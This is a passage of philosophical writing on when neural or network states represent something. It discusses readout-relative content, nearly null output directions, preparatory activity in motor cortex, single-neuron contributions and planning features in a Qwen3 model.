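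Yetman also drops the requirement that a representation could be wrong. A driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right, while someone who always holds an accurate map upside down will keep getting lost. Success therefore depends on how the system uses the state as well as on the state's accuracy. This shows that error doesn't always explain failure, but not that a state could represent something without any possibility of error.

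Yetman presents his conditions as sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary. Harding calls the three criteria building blocks for a theory, so neither philosopher offers a strict definition. A direction that fails the test for use therefore lacks the usual grounds for ascribing content, but this does not quite prove that it has none.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a network that compares pairs of inputs. It argues that part of the network can misrepresent two inputs as the same, and that this helps explain a wrong answer. The account relies on what the relevant states correlate with when the network runs normally. The restriction to normal runs matters because a patch that acts through a dormant direction can produce the expected output by a route the network never uses, and a test for use has to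 rule this out.

### When a direction is only nearly null

The sets x + ker W have exact boundaries, whereas the cases do not. Suppose the muscle's weights are (1, 0.99) instead of (1, 1). The patterns (10, 40), (25, 25) and (40, 10) now produce 49.6, 49.75 and 49.9 instead of 50. Strictly, they have three different contents because the weight of a single synapse changed by 0.01.

Ignoring small differences in output would not repair the account, because contents could then no longer sort patterns into sets. Suppose two patterns share a content if their outputs are within 0.2 of each other. Then the first pattern shares its content with the second, and the second with the third, but the first doesn't share its content with the third. Sorting requires any two patterns that share their content with a third to share it with each other. Dividing the outputs into fixed bands would meet this requirement,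 but some tiny differences would fall across a boundary, and the choice of boundary would need a reason.

The reader's noise might provide one. If a muscle's response to the same input varies by 1 from trial to trial, a difference of 0.15 will rarely matter on any single trial. Over thousands of trials, it could still shift the average response, and learning can respond to averages.

A difference matters to the extent that it contributes to the system's performance, whatever its size. The weakest directions of a language model's output matrix barely move the scores, yet they can decide between two close candidates. Shea makes the equivalent point that a very weak correlation may be enough to explain why an animal avoids predators, because being eaten is so harmful. Contribution to performance comes in degrees, with no natural cut-off. Shea accepts some indeterminacy in content for other reasons,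 and anyone who holds that readers fix content probably has to accept it here. On that view, the tuning that remains in output-potent directions while a monkey waits has a little content for the muscles, or it is indeterminate whether it has any.

### Being used and standing for something

A later reader can depend on a state without using it as a representation of anything. The starting position of a ball on a slope determines where the ball ends up but doesn't represent that place. In the example with p and q, the muscle never reads q, because the value of q turns into the value of p first.

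Shea describes a common model of representation, due to Peter Godfrey-Smith, on which a reader uses one thing as a guide to another that it can't access directly. Preparation doesn't obviously fit this model, because the preparatory state itself becomes the activity that follows. The possibility of error doesn't settle whether the preparatory state represents anything. A monkey that prepares for the wrong target will miss, but a badly wound clock also goes wrong without misrepresenting the time it should have kept.

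Better evidence would come from a process that uses the plan for something other than carrying it out. For example, in the largest Qwen3 model that Hanna and Ameisen tested, features for "accountant" made the model more likely to write "an" first. Writing "an" is not part of writing "accountant", and it is appropriate only because of the word that follows, so the model uses a state as a guide to a future word.

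Preparatory activity in motor cortex may have a reader in the body. Stretch sensors in people's muscles become less active before a movement that would stretch them, which is useful only because of the coming movement. If motor cortex drives this change, the reader would be using the preparatory activity as a guide to the reach. By contrast, the weak directions in Qwen's middle layers may help attention heads find an answer in a passage without representing the answer.

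### What a single neuron contributes

If content belongs to sets of population patterns, a single neuron's firing rate has no content of its own. In the two-neuron example, when the first neuron's rate is 10, the total can be anything from 10 upwards, depending on the other neuron. A statement such as "this cell codes for leftward reaches" then describes a correlation in one task and one period, and in motor cortex that correlation often doesn't persist from preparation into movement.

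Some teleosemanticists reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. A neuron's immediate readers are other neurons, which can do little on their own that counts as dealing with the outside world. Any content about the world therefore needs a reader on the scale of the whole animal, and one cell contributes very little to a reader that large.

The first neuron does, however, make a fixed contribution to the muscle's activation. With the other neuron held constant, one extra spike per second from the first raises the activation by 1, whether the monkey is preparing or moving. This contribution still depends on the reader and the time, since the same spike may reduce the activation of a different muscle, or of the same muscle a moment later.

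Philosophers who work on brains and networks mostly accept that patterns carry content. Shea treats the prefrontal activity in Mante's experiment as one vehicle that varies along two dimensions. For Harding, the vehicle is the whole set of activation vectors that a task produces. The readout-relative view goes further, because the reader determines both what patterns mean and which ones count as the same vehicle. The same cells can then hold one vehicle for the left arm and another for the right at the same moment.

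This may not be true of every cell. Churchland and colleagues found that other descriptions fit some neurons' preparatory activity better than the population's movement patterns did, and they thought it plausible that some cells represent a known feature of the task, such as where the target appears.
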